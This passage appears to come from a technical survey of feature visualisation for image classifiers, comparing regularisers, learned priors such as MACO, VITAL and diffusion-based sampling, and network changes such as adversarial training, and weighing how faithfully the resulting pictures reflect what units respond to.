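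According to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, using jitter alone often gives crisp, high-resolution images, but the colours remain unnatural and the same fragments still recur across the picture without forming a coherent whole.

### Scattered parts

Mahendran and Vedaldi obtained their scrambled images of geese and tree frogs from 300-step runs with a smoothness penalty and jitter. They used AlexNet and two later networks, VGG-M and VGG-VD-16. Every image contained recognisable parts of the right object, and some contained whole instances of it.

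The size of the parts depended on the network as well as the regulariser. VGG-VD-16 produced much larger objects than the other two networks under the same settings, and its images showed feather patterns and rough frog skin. Mahendran and Vedaldi had first divided each unit's activation by a measure of its range, so that regularisation strengths would be roughly comparable across networks. Larger structures in a visualisation therefore don't necessarily mean that the regulariser was stronger.

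The scattering is consistent with at least three explanations. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute it to the network's tolerance of big changes in pose and occlusion, which means a scrambled goose excites the unit about as well as an intact one. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues offers two more explanations for a bell pepper visualisation with pieces of pepper all over the image. The network may have learned only local features, such as shiny green skin. Or it may have learned what a whole pepper looks like, but a search that changes pixels separately can more easily add another patch of skin than assemble one pepper.

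### Getting a single object

Some evidence for the last explanation comes from centre-biased regularisation, a method in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. The researchers had noticed in preliminary runs that very heavy smoothing, by blur or total variation, gives a single, centred but blurry object. They published no pictures of those runs, but they based the method on this observation. It starts with the blurry object and sharpens it without letting new copies appear.

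The method has five phases. The first three last 150 steps each, and smoothing weakens with each one while the step size falls from 11 to 6 to 1. The image grows by 20% at the start of the second and third phases, and random shifts stay close to its centre. The fourth phase changes only the central region for 30 steps, and the fifth applies jitter across the whole image for 10 steps to even out the sharpness. For the "milk can" output, the published sequence starts with a blurry can and ends with a sharp one.

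Centre-biased pictures had far fewer duplicated fragments than ordinary ones, though the method doesn't guarantee a single object. Both kinds of picture came from the same units in the same network, so less scattered pictures could also excite those units. In the milk can run, contrary to the usual account, a single object appears while smoothing is strongest and remains as smoothing weakens. A picture at a given final strength can evidently depend on the strengths used earlier in the run, which a sweep of separate runs from random noise would not reveal.

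It is less clear how much the smoothing schedule contributes to the result, because the method also restricts where the image can change. This restriction assumes that pictures have one central subject. That assumption is reasonable for ImageNet photographs, but it comes from the researchers rather than from the milk can unit.

Another method produces coherent pictures by changing the starting image instead of the regulariser. For each class, it sorts about 1,300 training photographs into ten clusters by a late layer's responses, averages the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, and starts the ascent from that blurry average. This made the colours more natural and the layouts more coherent. One average for the milk can class contained a brown surface, and the finished picture shows a milk can on a table. Adding centre bias brought no substantial further improvement.

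Here the starting image supplies part of the layout but doesn't determine the result. Ascent from blends of two photographs usually settled on one type of scene rather than a mixture. Starting from a stuffed or cut-open pepper led to a whole pepper. For one unit in a late hidden layer, starting images as different as a photocopier and a truck led to much the same yellow dog.

With a regulariser and a good starting image, a search can produce a convincing picture that activates another unit more than the intended one. For example, the classifier gave some "grocery store" visualisations a higher probability of being "custard apple" or "fig" than "grocery store".

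### Do the pictures run from edges to objects?

The published pictures cover most of the stages that people describe, but no single sweep goes through all of them. The full sequence has to be pieced together from different regularisers, classes and papers:

| What the picture shows | What produces it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | no regulariser | the weak end of the rows in Yosinski and colleagues |
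| Repeated motifs, such as ostrich heads without bodies | a penalty on pixel values alone | earlier pictures reprinted in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* |
| Larger parts in the wrong places | a smoothness penalty, often with jitter | the geese and frogs in Mahendran and Vedaldi |
| One blurry object | very heavy smoothing | described without pictures in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* |
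| One sharp object | smoothing that weakens during the run, plus centre bias | the milk can in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* |
| A failed image | too much L2 decay | the strong end of one row in Yosinski and colleagues |

The boundary between repeated motifs and scattered parts is a matter of judgement. Several dog heads without bodies are repeated motifs, while a head, a paw and a tail in the wrong places are scattered parts, but many pictures contain both.

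The popular description is weakest at its beginning, because in all of these comparisons a weakly regularised class output gives noise with scraps of edge and texture, not clean edges. *Feature Visualization* adds that a long enough unregularised run tends to show some of what the unit detects, buried under high-frequency patterns. The more complex content can therefore be present even without regularisation. The article also notes that blurring and total variation discourage legitimate edges along with noise, so a stronger penalty removes edges rather than combining them into something more complex.

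Heavy smoothing can apparently give one object, but a blurry one, and still heavier smoothing gives nothing. The sharp, whole objects in the literature on hand-designed regularisers needed a schedule, a bias towards the centre or a helpful starting image, not just a higher λ. As a smoothness penalty gets stronger, the pictures go roughly from noise to larger parts, rather than from edges to objects.

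### Strong jitter can weaken the activation

*Feature Visualization* combines jitter of up to 16 pixels with small rotations and changes of scale, a recipe that is still in use. It reports that even small transformations are very effective, especially alongside a penalty on high frequencies. Its demonstration, for one channel in a middle layer of GoogLeNet, jitters the image by one pixel, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and rescales it by up to about 10%. That run also appears to use preconditioning, which the demonstrations of noise and frequency penalties do not use, so the improvement may not be due to the transformations alone.

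Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, used nearly the same method but had to change the jitter. ResNet18 is a small convolutional network built from blocks, each of which adds its input to the result of its own computation. Longon used the visualisations as test images, so their activations had to be accurate. High jitter did not reliably produce a strong activation in the target neuron, which sat at the centre of a channel. Longon therefore switched jitter off in two early blocks, used 4 pixels in the next layers and kept the default 16 pixels in the later ones, accepting some loss of interpretability.

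A probable reason is that a neuron in an early layer receives only a small patch of the image. A shift of 16 pixels can move a pattern most of the way out of that patch, so the image has to excite the neuron at many neighbouring positions instead of exciting it very strongly at one. Whatever the cause, a setting that makes a picture clearer can make it a worse example of what excites the neuron, and a viewer cannot tell this from the picture alone.

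Varying the jitter by layer can also distort comparisons of size. Longon looked for channels in which a block's input responds most strongly to a small version of a pattern and the block's own computation to a larger version, so that their sum responds to both. He found 23 such channels in one block and 46 in a later one, about 18% of the channels in each. Judging by the description of the settings, the visualisations of the larger versions seem to have had more jitter (4 pixels compared with none in the earlier block, and 16 compared with 4 in the later one). Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter makes structures larger, so part of the visible difference in size could come from the regulariser.

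Longon's numerical tests depend less on the choice of jitter than the pictures do. One test doubles the size of the central part of the input channel's visualisation and checks that the block's own computation responds more strongly to the enlarged version. The result doesn't depend on how the larger pattern's visualisation looks. The choice of jitter could still affect the other test, which requires the final sum's responses to both visualisations to be within a factor of 1.5 of each other.

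### Measuring a sweep

None of these works measures how the picture changes in an activation maximisation sweep, and no published sweep of a hand-designed regulariser seems to do so. It wouldn't be hard to record, at each strength, the activation, the share of contrast at each spatial frequency, and the number of separate copies of a part in the picture. Doing this for many units and several starting images would show whether the progression from small to large is typical, and whether it happens gradually or in jumps.

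Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the effect of strength on a related task, reconstructing photographs from the output of a network layer. They multiplied the reconstruction term by a constant C, instead of the penalty by λ, so a small C means strong regularisation. They tested values of C from 1 to 300 on every layer of AlexNet, with 100 validation photographs.

Strong regularisation made reconstructions from early layers match the photograph's representation much less closely, but it made little or no difference to the match for deep layers. The researchers also compared how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels in the reconstructions and in real photographs. Agreement was best with a little regularisation for early layers and with more for intermediate layers, while the amount mattered much less for the deepest layers. But the 13 volunteers in a study found strongly regularised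 reconstructions from very deep layers easier to understand.

In the deep layers, regularisation changed how easily a person could interpret the image but barely changed how closely the layer's response matched its response to the original. The regulariser affected which image was produced from among those that give nearly the same response. Activation maximisation may behave differently because it optimises for an extreme response rather than a match to an existing one. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that a clearer image is a better account of the unit.

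### Settings chosen by eye

The researchers in these studies mostly tuned their settings until the pictures looked good, and they said so. Yosinski and colleagues selected interpretable examples for the gorilla and the other classes, and hand-picked the units in their figure of the network's layers. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* calls its main comparison a subjective judgement. Its choice to average 15 photographs at a time rests on unpublished trials with 1, 50, 100 and 200, and its finding about heavy smoothing also rests on unpublished trials.

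Someone who searches many settings can find recognisable pictures by luck. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of settings gave something gorilla-like for a unit that doesn't respond especially to gorillas. A person who tried 300 settings would get about six such pictures, and would probably keep them if they knew the class was "gorilla". This is less of a concern for Yosinski and colleagues' pictures, because one of their four settings also produced most of the pictures for other classes. A setting that worked on gorillas only by luck would be unlikely to also give recognisable beetles.

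Some of the visualised beetles have structure that spans more than 100 pixels. Yosinski and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier has learned something about whole objects, not just local texture. This argument is reasonable, because blurring an image and slightly shrinking its pixel values add no information about beetles. It supports the modest conclusion that, for some units, some settings bring out large structure that came from the network. Because the examples were chosen, they don't show how often that happens.

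Unselected pictures give a better idea of typical results. Mahendran and Vedaldi printed the first few units from each convolutional layer rather than choosing them by appearance. Some of the patterns evoked objects or parts of objects, but most were hard to name. Yosinski and colleagues also published one picture for every channel in all five convolutional layers, using a single setting. Both displays vary the unit at a fixed regularisation strength. A comparable display for a sweep would show the same unselected units at every strength.

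## Image comparisons with priors taken from real images

Smoothness penalties and jitter can't arrange parts into a whole animal, so several methods take that information from photographs. One uses only the average contrast at each spatial frequency. Others use the network's internal responses to fifty photographs, or what a second network has learned from a large collection. In general, the more information a method takes from photographs, the more often it produces a whole object. But it also becomes harder to tell whether a whole dog, for example, appears because of what the unit responds to or only because dogs in photographs are whole.

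### Searching among a generator's pictures

Nguyen and colleagues' deep generator method (2016) borrows more from real images than the other early methods do. It starts with a generator network that reverses part of a classifier. A late layer of AlexNet encodes a photograph as 4,096 numbers, and the generator turns such a code back into a picture. The generator was trained to match the original photograph's pixels and features, and to fool another network that tried to tell generated pictures from real ones.

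To visualise a unit, the program freezes the generator G and feeds its output into the classifier. It picks a starting code z, generates the picture G(z) and measures the activation. The gradient passes back through the classifier to the pixels, and then through the generator to the code. Each step is

z ← z + ε · ∂a(G(z))/∂z

The code's 4,096 numbers together describe the whole picture. Changing a few of them can turn a dog's head or swap its background, but few codes are likely to produce an extra eye, which gradient ascent on pixels can easily add.

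The code also needs limits, because values far outside the range that photographs produce give pictures that no longer look real. Nguyen and colleagues therefore clipped each value to a normal range and added a small penalty on the size of the code. These limits have adjustable strengths, unlike the restriction to the generator's output, so a sweep over them would be possible.

The same generator supplies colour, lighting, texture and layout for every unit. So if it produces a lighthouse for one unit and a bakery for another, the difference must come from the units or the random starting codes. But features the two pictures share, such as a single subject in natural light, may come entirely from the generator.

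### Borrowing only the spectrum

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues wanted clear pictures from modern networks without using a generator, because they considered it impossible to separate a generator's contribution from the classifier's. The usual method of preconditioning and random transformations had stopped working on newer networks. The researchers made ten visualisations for each of the 1,000 class outputs of a vision transformer and averaged their spectra. The visualisations had far more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do, a difference they did not see in older networks such as VGG.

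Their method, MACO, treats the image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude r, which is its contrast, and a phase φ, which determines where its light stripes fall. MACO works as follows:

1. Measure the magnitude of every wave in a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and take the averages.
2. Give the new image exactly these magnitudes and never change them.
3. Raise the activation by gradient ascent on the phases alone, with random crops and added noise at each step.

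MACO has no λ, since its fixed magnitudes set the balance between coarse and fine patterns that λ controlled in the wave example. The smoothness penalty in that example depended on each wave's amplitude and not on its position, so every image MACO can produce has the same quadratic roughness, apart from small effects at the borders. MACO therefore fixes the amount of fine detail but lets the optimisation change where it appears.

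Fel and colleagues chose to optimise phase because people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO's constraint keeps only the magnitude spectrum natural, although they describe it as keeping the pictures within the space of natural images. Random phases with the same magnitudes give a cloud-like picture, which satisfies the constraint as well as a picture of a white shark does. The spectra of real photographs also differ from the average. A photograph of a zebra has extra energy at the frequency of the stripes, which MACO cannot add because it fixes the magnitudes.

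A whole object in a MACO picture is thus fairly good evidence about the network, since an average spectrum doesn't describe any particular object. But whole objects seem to be less common. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found that MACO's class visualisations for a ResNet50 and a vision transformer were highly repetitive, much like those from the older method.

### Matching the network's response to photographs

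VITAL, the method that Görgün and colleagues propose, changes the image until the network's inner layers respond to it much as they respond to a set of reference photographs. It does not try to maximise the activation. For a class output, the references are 50 random training photographs of that class. For an inner unit, they are the 50 patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

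The program matches one channel at a time. Suppose a channel detects snouts at four positions, and its values for the current image are 0.7, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, so the image appears to contain three snouts. The program sorts the channel's values for each reference photograph and averages the sorted lists. If most of the photographs contain one snout, the average might be 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The program assigns the largest of these targets to the position with the largest current value, the next largest to the next, and so on, which gives targets of 0.1, 0, 0.9 and 0.2 in the original order. Reducing the squared differences between the values and their targets leaves one snout unchanged and weakens the other two. Repeated parts disappear because photographs rarely contain them, however strongly they would excite the unit.

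Sorting discards position, though, so the targets are the same whether the snout is in the middle or in a corner. The program also matches eyes and snouts in separate channels, so nothing within one layer keeps the eyes next to the snout. The arrangement has to come from deeper channels that respond to larger pieces of the image. This fits the failures Görgün and colleagues report, including a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure and trouble with complicated scenes such as an ambulance.

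The choice of layers affects the picture much as regularisation strength does elsewhere. In ResNet50, matching only an early layer gives colours and textures, while matching a deeper layer gives more shape and structure but also more high-frequency noise. The researchers got the best results by matching all five of the blocks they tested. Pictures can therefore range from textures to objects even when λ and the network stay the same.

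For inner units, VITAL adds relevance weighting. A unit that detects beaks may have reference patches full of grass, and matching without it would put grass in the visualisation. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the unit's activation backwards through the network and divides it among earlier neurons according to their contribution. VITAL multiplies each earlier activation by this share before matching, so grass that merely accompanies beaks has little weight.

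Visualisations of class outputs normally don't use this weighting. Görgün and colleagues compare pictures with and without it for "agaric", a class of mushrooms. The unweighted picture shows a mushroom with its stem, while the weighted one shows only the cap and the colour of the spore print. They describe this as a trade-off between how well people understand the picture and how faithful it is to the model's reasoning. If the relevance scores are right, the stem came from the photographs and the class output hardly uses it.

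The unweighted method uses the class label only to select the photographs, and the matching uses only the layers before the output. Replacing ResNet50's final layer with random numbers would therefore not change the mushroom VITAL produces.

VITAL can also penalise total variation and the L2 norm, which measures the overall size of the pixel values. For inner units, each penalty has a default weight of 0.000003. Görgün and colleagues varied both weights on ResNet50, but they show only pictures of inner units, without scores or a description of how the pictures changed. They say that the method already works reasonably without these penalties, which remove remaining noise and small artefacts. This implies that the matching, not the penalties, produces the objects. Without measurements, we can't tell at what weight the penalties would start to remove real structure.

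### What the automatic scores measure

Görgün and colleagues tested whether each classifier assigns the visualisations of its class outputs to the right class, and ran the same test with CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. Each cell in the table gives the classifier's accuracy followed by CLIP's, in per cent. "Fourier" is the older method with preconditioning. The last column gives CLIP's accuracy on real photographs that the classifier gets right.

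| Network | Fourier | MACO | VITAL | Photographs (CLIP only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.3 / 6.7 | 29.4 / 12.9 | 99.9 / 66.6 | 69.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 15.5 / 4.9 | 9.2 / 9.3 | 99.9 / 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1 / 2.8 | 66.1 / 7.2 | 100.0 / 63.5 | 65.7 |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3 / 1.7 | 44.3 / 3.9 | 99.8 / 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0 / 10.3 | 24.9 / 17.5 | 89.6 / 56.0 | 65.8 |

The low accuracies for MACO are surprising, since MACO optimises its images to raise the same output that the test examines. ResNet50 classified MACO's "Maltese dog" picture as a silky terrier, with coral reef in second place. Görgün and colleagues blame irrelevant features in the pictures. Another possible cause is that the program optimised small random crops, whereas the test used the whole image.

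The researchers also report the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated images with those of real ones; a lower score means a closer match. For ResNet50, the FID was 422 for the Fourier method, 361 for MACO and 59 for VITAL. DeepInversion, an earlier method that raises the class score while matching simple feature statistics, had a still lower FID of 36, but CLIP recognised only 29.9% of its images.

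These measures show that VITAL's pictures are recognisable and resemble photographs, which was its aim, but not that they are faithful. A program that ignored the unit and returned a training photograph of the right class would do very well on all the measures. Fel and colleagues left methods with learned priors out of their benchmark because such a prior inevitably improves the FID. The same objection applies to VITAL, and Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is aligned with their objective. Both papers also include experiments with people.

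A test on 90 inner neurons of ResNet50 is more relevant to faithfulness. For each neuron, Görgün and colleagues compared activations on the visualisations with activations on the 50 ImageNet photographs that excite it most. Their score, an area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen visualisation excites the neuron more than a randomly chosen photograph from this set. It was 56% for VITAL, 31% for the Fourier method and 26% for MACO. VITAL roughly matched the best photographs in ImageNet, which is respectable. The low scores of the other two are odd, because they are meant to find images that excite the neuron strongly. Random transformations may be part of the reason, as with the strong jitter that Longon had to reduce.

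### From one picture to a distribution of pictures

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the single best picture with a whole distribution of pictures. Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images. They look for another distribution, q, whose average activation is at least some target m, and which otherwise differs from p as little as possible. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

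KL(q‖p) = the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q

which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Zhou and colleagues call this the KL-minimal soft-constraint principle. It is "soft" because only the average has to reach m, so individual pictures can fall short.

The solution turns out to be

q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βa(x)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, put this formula into the divergence between q_β and any other candidate q. Writing E_q[a] for the average activation under q, we get

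KL(q‖q_β) = KL(q‖p) − βE_q[a] + log Z

The left side can't be negative, and E_q[a] is at least m, so

KL(q‖p) ≥ βm − log Z

No distribution that meets the target can be closer to p than this. If we choose β so that q_β has an average activation of exactly m, then q_β reaches the limit, and it is the only distribution that does. (If natural images already average m or more, β is zero and the answer is p itself.)

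When β is small, the prior dominates. Suppose 10% of natural images contain a dog and give an activation of 5, while the rest give 0. At β = 0 the distribution is p, so 10% of images contain dogs. The share rises to 58% at β = 0.5 and 94% at β = 1, but the other images always keep some probability. Zhou and colleagues also prove that the average activation never falls as β rises. This is the counterpart of the earlier result that activation at exact maximisers never rises with λ.

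### The same λ again

The most probable image under q_β is the one that maximises log p(x) + βa(x). Dividing by β doesn't change which image wins, so it also maximises

a(x) + (1/β) log p(x)

This is a(x) − λR(x) with R(x) = −log p(x) and λ = 1/β. Strong regularisation and a small β are therefore the same thing here. Three invented images show how this penalty can favour a whole animal over scattered parts:

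- scattered pieces of a dog, with activation 10 and a probability of one in a billion
- a whole dog, with activation 8 and a probability of one in a million
- an empty lawn, with activation 0 and a probability of one in ten thousand

The scattered pieces score highest up to λ = 0.29, the whole dog from there to λ = 1.74, and the lawn above that. The whole dog is therefore the best picture over a wide range of regularisation strengths, even though the unit responds most strongly to the scattered pieces.

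Zhou and colleagues interpret λ slightly differently. They treat any regulariser as an implied prior proportional to exp(−λR(x)), so using total variation, for example, means assuming that images are smooth. The two interpretations give the same best image but different distributions around it.

### The most probable image need not be typical

For comparison, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody will ever see it. Typical sequences have about 600 heads. Each is less probable than all heads, but there are vastly more of them.

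Zhou and colleagues make the same point with a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions. If an image consisted of d independent values, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the most probable image would be all zeros, and a typical image would be about √d away from it. With 100 values that distance is 10, and the chance that an image falls within 5 of the most probable one is less than one in a million. Real images have over 100,000 values, so the distance could be far larger.

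For a simple smoothness prior, the all-zero image is uniform grey, which almost no photograph resembles. A better prior would not necessarily solve the problem. Even with a perfect p(x), the search finds the image that maximises a(x) − λR(x), which could be unusually plain or unusually exciting compared with most images drawn from q_β. The remedy is to draw several images from q_β and look for what they have in common. It is uncertain how much this matters for photographs, because nobody knows the true p(x) and the calculation assumes a bell-shaped distribution.

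Zhou and colleagues generate the images with a diffusion model, a network that starts with pure noise and removes a little at each step. At every step, their sampler, EnergyDPS, has the model predict the finished picture, measures the unit's activation on that prediction, and nudges the noisy picture to raise the activation. β sets the size of the nudge. The nudge approximates a correction that would give exact samples from q_β but generally cannot be computed. EnergyDPS stops nudging once the activation passes a cap.

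### A test with points and a test with pictures

The clearest numbers in Zhou and colleagues come from a toy problem with no images and no neural network. Points on a plane form four clusters, and the "activation" depends only on a point's direction from the centre. They compared q_β with a hard cutoff that keeps only points above a threshold, much as one might keep only the most strongly activating photographs. They set both to the same average activation and measured the distance from the original points on a scale from 0 to 1. At average activations of 5, 6 and 7, the distances were 0.15, 0.31 and 0.51 for q_β, and 0.20, 0.42 and 0.62 for the cutoff. q_β also changed less when the target moved slightly.

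In another toy comparison, optimisation with a regulariser moved much further from the original points than EnergyDPS did. But the regulariser was the negative of the point's vertical coordinate, which is unrelated to the four clusters. The result therefore shows the effect of a badly chosen prior, and is little evidence about total variation or jitter on images.

The image experiments use DINOv3, a self-supervised vision model, trained on images without labels. It is not a classifier. The units are features rather than single neurons. An additional network extracted them from one inner layer by re-expressing the layer's output as a small number of active components. The results may carry over to image classifiers, but these experiments don't test that.

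For 100 randomly chosen features, the researchers tuned each method to reach a similar activation, between about 15 and 17. EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on QualiCLIP and 6.8 on NRQM, two automatic measures of image quality, compared with 0.42 and 4.5 for MACO. DiffExplainer, which steers a text-to-image model by adjusting its prompt, scored 0.33 and 6.7. At a later layer, EnergyDPS and MACO were practically tied on QualiCLIP. The comparison with MACO needs caution. Zhou and colleagues expand the name differently and describe a search over pixels without mentioning fixed magnitudes, so they may not have tested the method that Fel and colleagues proposed.

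In an experiment close to a sweep, 2,000 pictures were generated for one feature at each of several nudge strengths, and each set was compared with pictures made without a nudge. The distance between them was 29.7 at an average activation of 6.2, 49.5 at 10.3 and 64.7 at 16.2, compared with 0.3 between two sets made without a nudge. The theory predicts this increase for any unit, so the result is a check on the sampler and not a discovery about DINOv3.

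For another feature, the images at low activations showed green surfaces and white lines like those of a tennis court, often with no clear ball. At high activations they showed a tennis ball, with more varied surroundings. With this prior, stronger regularisation moved the images away from the object and towards its usual setting, unlike the popular progression from edges to objects. This is a single chosen example, so it shows only that the effect can occur.

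### Did the object come from the unit or the prior?

When a visualisation shows a whole object, the object may come from the prior. In the example with the three images, the best picture with the prior was a whole dog, although the unit preferred scattered pieces. The picture's activation doesn't show whether the prior added the whole object, because the whole dog also activates the unit. A picture can contain something the unit responds to even when most of the picture is irrelevant to the unit.

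An experiment by Görgün and colleagues gives some idea of how much the prior alone can affect the visualisations. They kept the unit fixed and added photographs from other classes to VITAL's references. CLIP recognised 66.6% of the visualisations before the change, 61.0% after they added 5 wrong photographs, 56.2% after 10 and 47.3% after 20. ResNet50 was the same throughout, so the photographs caused the decline. ResNet50 itself still classified at least 99.8% of the visualisations correctly, so its accuracy did not reveal the decline.

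Zhou and colleagues replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces. The QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and NRQM hardly changed. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the explanation. Quality scores can't measure what the pictures had in common under both priors. That would be more useful to know, since whatever appears under both is more likely to come from the feature.

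In their most striking demonstration, they searched for pictures that excite a DINOv3 feature and also match a text prompt about a great white shark. As the match to the prompt rose from 4 to 41, the activation stayed between 16 and 18, but the content changed markedly and the prompt came to dominate. Replacing the prompt with a reference photograph had a similar effect, and the pictures drifted towards copies of the photograph. Evidently, very different pictures can excite the same feature about equally, so which of them we see depends on something other than the feature. Here that was a deliberately chosen prompt, but in ordinary use it is the prior, which nobody chose with that feature in mind.

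VITAL selects new photographs for each unit, so two pictures can differ because the photographs did. In this respect, it is harder to tell what came from the network with VITAL than with a generator. Görgün and colleagues criticise generators for this lack of clarity, but their own method has the same problem unless the relevance weighting removes it.

Hand-designed regularisers can also distort visualisations. In the wave example, the smoothness penalty hid the stripes to which the unit was most sensitive. It therefore seems too generous of Fel and colleagues to call frequency penalties and random transformations faithful on the grounds that they depend only on the model under study. The main difference is that a learned prior can add a whole object, such as a dog, which a viewer is much more likely to mistake for something the network has learned.

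There is still a good argument for using a strong prior. A classifier in use receives photographs, and unconstrained ascent produces images unlike any it will receive. Training never shaped its response to such images, so a very high activation on one may be an accident, unrelated to what the unit normally does. Zhou and colleagues add that natural images are a sensible reference because the model exists to represent them and people can interpret them.

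If the aim is to learn how a unit behaves on photographs, as in the definition of "faithful" used here, then p(x) is part of the question, not just a way to make the pictures look better. This argument justifies reading a picture as an example of a natural image that excites the unit, but not concluding that the unit needs everything in the picture. It also doesn't apply to questions about unusual inputs, such as adversarial examples, and Zhou and colleagues concede that a natural-image prior can miss unnatural evidence that the model uses.

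One could separate the two readings by cutting the dog in the finished picture into pieces, moving them around, and measuring the activation again. If the activation barely changes, the unit didn't require the original arrangement. Neither Görgün and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report this test on their pictures.

### A plausible picture that ignores the unit

When a smoothness penalty is too strong, the search produces uniform grey, which is an obvious failure. Too strong a learned prior is harder to notice, because it produces a realistic picture unrelated to the unit, such as the empty lawn. At β = 0, the diffusion model makes ordinary pictures, and their average activation for the DINOv3 feature in the sweep was about 0.001.

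Zhou and colleagues found a less obvious case with DEXTER, which searches for the words of a prompt to give a text-to-image model. For a feature that seems to respond to wing-like shapes, DEXTER's best picture reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. The likely reason is that some visual patterns have no good description in words, so no prompt produces them, and the text-to-image model makes a convincing picture of something else. This result comes from one feature in a model without class outputs, and prompts may work better for a class such as "daisy", which already has a name.

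Printing each picture's activation beside it, along with the activations of some ordinary photographs, would reveal this kind of failure. This check would have missed the problem with the pictures made with the shark prompt, because their activations were as high as those from any other method.

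## Experiments that change the network and keep the regulariser fixed

Researchers can also swap the network and keep the regulariser, step size, number of steps and starting images the same. Any difference in the pictures must then come from the network, whereas in a sweep of regularisation strength, which keeps the network fixed, it comes from the regulariser.

The argument has a gap, because keeping the regulariser's settings fixed doesn't always keep its strength fixed. The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the activations, and the same blur smooths more in a network with small gradients, because the image changes less between blurs. Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey that networks of different depths often need different settings to give their best pictures. The comparison is safest between networks with the same architecture, or without a regulariser, since there is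 then no penalty to offset the activation.

### One architecture, four classes or a thousand

Punjabi and Katsaggelos (2017), in *Visualization of Feature Evolution During Convolutional Neural Network Training*, trained the convolutional network VGG-16 to tell apart four ImageNet classes: tree frog, flamingo, pool table and hamburger. They used 4,800 photographs for training and 400 for validation. They regularised every visualisation in the same way, by clipping pixel values to the normal range and, every four steps, applying a 5×5 median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

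After one pass through the training photographs, the network was 60% accurate, and the pictures showed very little. After four passes, they showed green lines for the frog, pink shapes for the flamingo, brown shapes for the hamburger and a strong horizontal line for the pool table. Accuracy eventually reached 93%, and the pictures became more complex but never looked much like the objects. The researchers also visualised the same four classes in a VGG-16 trained on all of ImageNet and found frog eyes, flamingo necks, pool balls and hamburger buns.

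The visualisations changed from lines to recognisable parts although the median filter stayed the same. Punjabi and Katsaggelos conclude that a network learns features only as complex as its task requires. But the two networks also had different amounts of training data, 4,800 photographs for one and more than a million for the other.

A third network helps to separate the two explanations. It started with the ImageNet weights and a new output layer, and was trained on the four classes. It reached 96% accuracy, and its pictures fell between those of the other two networks. They showed what were arguably frog eyes and, at one stage, what looked like red balls on felt. They were still simpler than the ImageNet network's pictures. Lack of data can't fully explain that, since this network had already learned from all of ImageNet. A difference in the scale of the activations might explain it,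 because the new output layer began with random weights, and weaker gradients would make the median filter have a relatively stronger effect.

With further training, accuracy fell back to 93% and features of one class began to appear in pictures of others. Frog eyes turned up in other pictures, and pink necks in those of the frog and the pool table. Punjabi and Katsaggelos suspect overfitting but say this needs more testing. They had one picture per class at each stage and judged them all by eye, knowing which class each belonged to.

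Their earliest picture comes after a full pass through the training data. An untrained network with random weights would be a better baseline, because any structure in its pictures must come from the architecture and the recipe. Published visualisations of untrained classifiers seem to be rare. Such pictures might not be featureless, because Muzellec and colleagues found fine-grained gradients even in an untrained ResNet50.

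### Adversarially trained classifiers

The most striking comparison dispenses with the regulariser altogether. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with one that had gone through *adversarial training*. In adversarial training, the program alters each training photograph in the way that hurts the network most, within a small limit, and then adjusts the weights to do better on the altered photograph. In symbols, it looks for weights that minimise the average of

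max loss(x + δ), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, and ε was 3 for pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of size ε spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image alters each value by less than 1% of the range, which a person would hardly notice.

Engstrom and colleagues ran plain gradient ascent on units in the last layer before the class outputs. For the standard network, the results often resembled the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out. The results for the adversarially trained network showed recognisable features, such as stripes and red limbs. The same unit gave the same feature from different starting images, including random noise, and the feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

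These features are not always whole objects. Whole objects did appear in a related test, which started from noise and changed the image until that layer responded as it had to a given photograph. The result looked like the photograph when the network was adversarially trained, even for classes that were not in the training data, but not when the network was standard. Mahendran and Vedaldi had relied on a regulariser for this kind of reconstruction.

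Both networks are ResNet-50s and neither run had a penalty, so differences in activation scale can't have changed the balance between activation and penalty. This experiment is therefore much cleaner than the one with the median filter, although here too the researchers judged the pictures by eye. They also visualised a standard VGG16 with jitter and random rotation. These pictures were better than unregularised ones, but still far less recognisable than those made without any regulariser from the adversarially trained network.

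### How training can do the regulariser's work

The wave example suggests why training against tiny changes has this effect. A change of size ε can raise the activation of a linear unit by at most ε‖g‖, where g is the gradient. The unit in that example had a sensitivity of 1 to the coarse wave and 5 to the fine one, so ‖g‖ = √26, or about 5.1. Nearly all of that comes from the fine wave, so faint, fine stripes can raise the activation almost as much as any change of the same size.

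Suppose adversarial training cuts the sensitivity to the fine wave from 5 to 0.5. The largest possible change then falls to about 1.1ε, and the best picture at λ = 0 has half as much fine contrast as coarse. The original unit needed λ = 0.1 to reach the same ratio.

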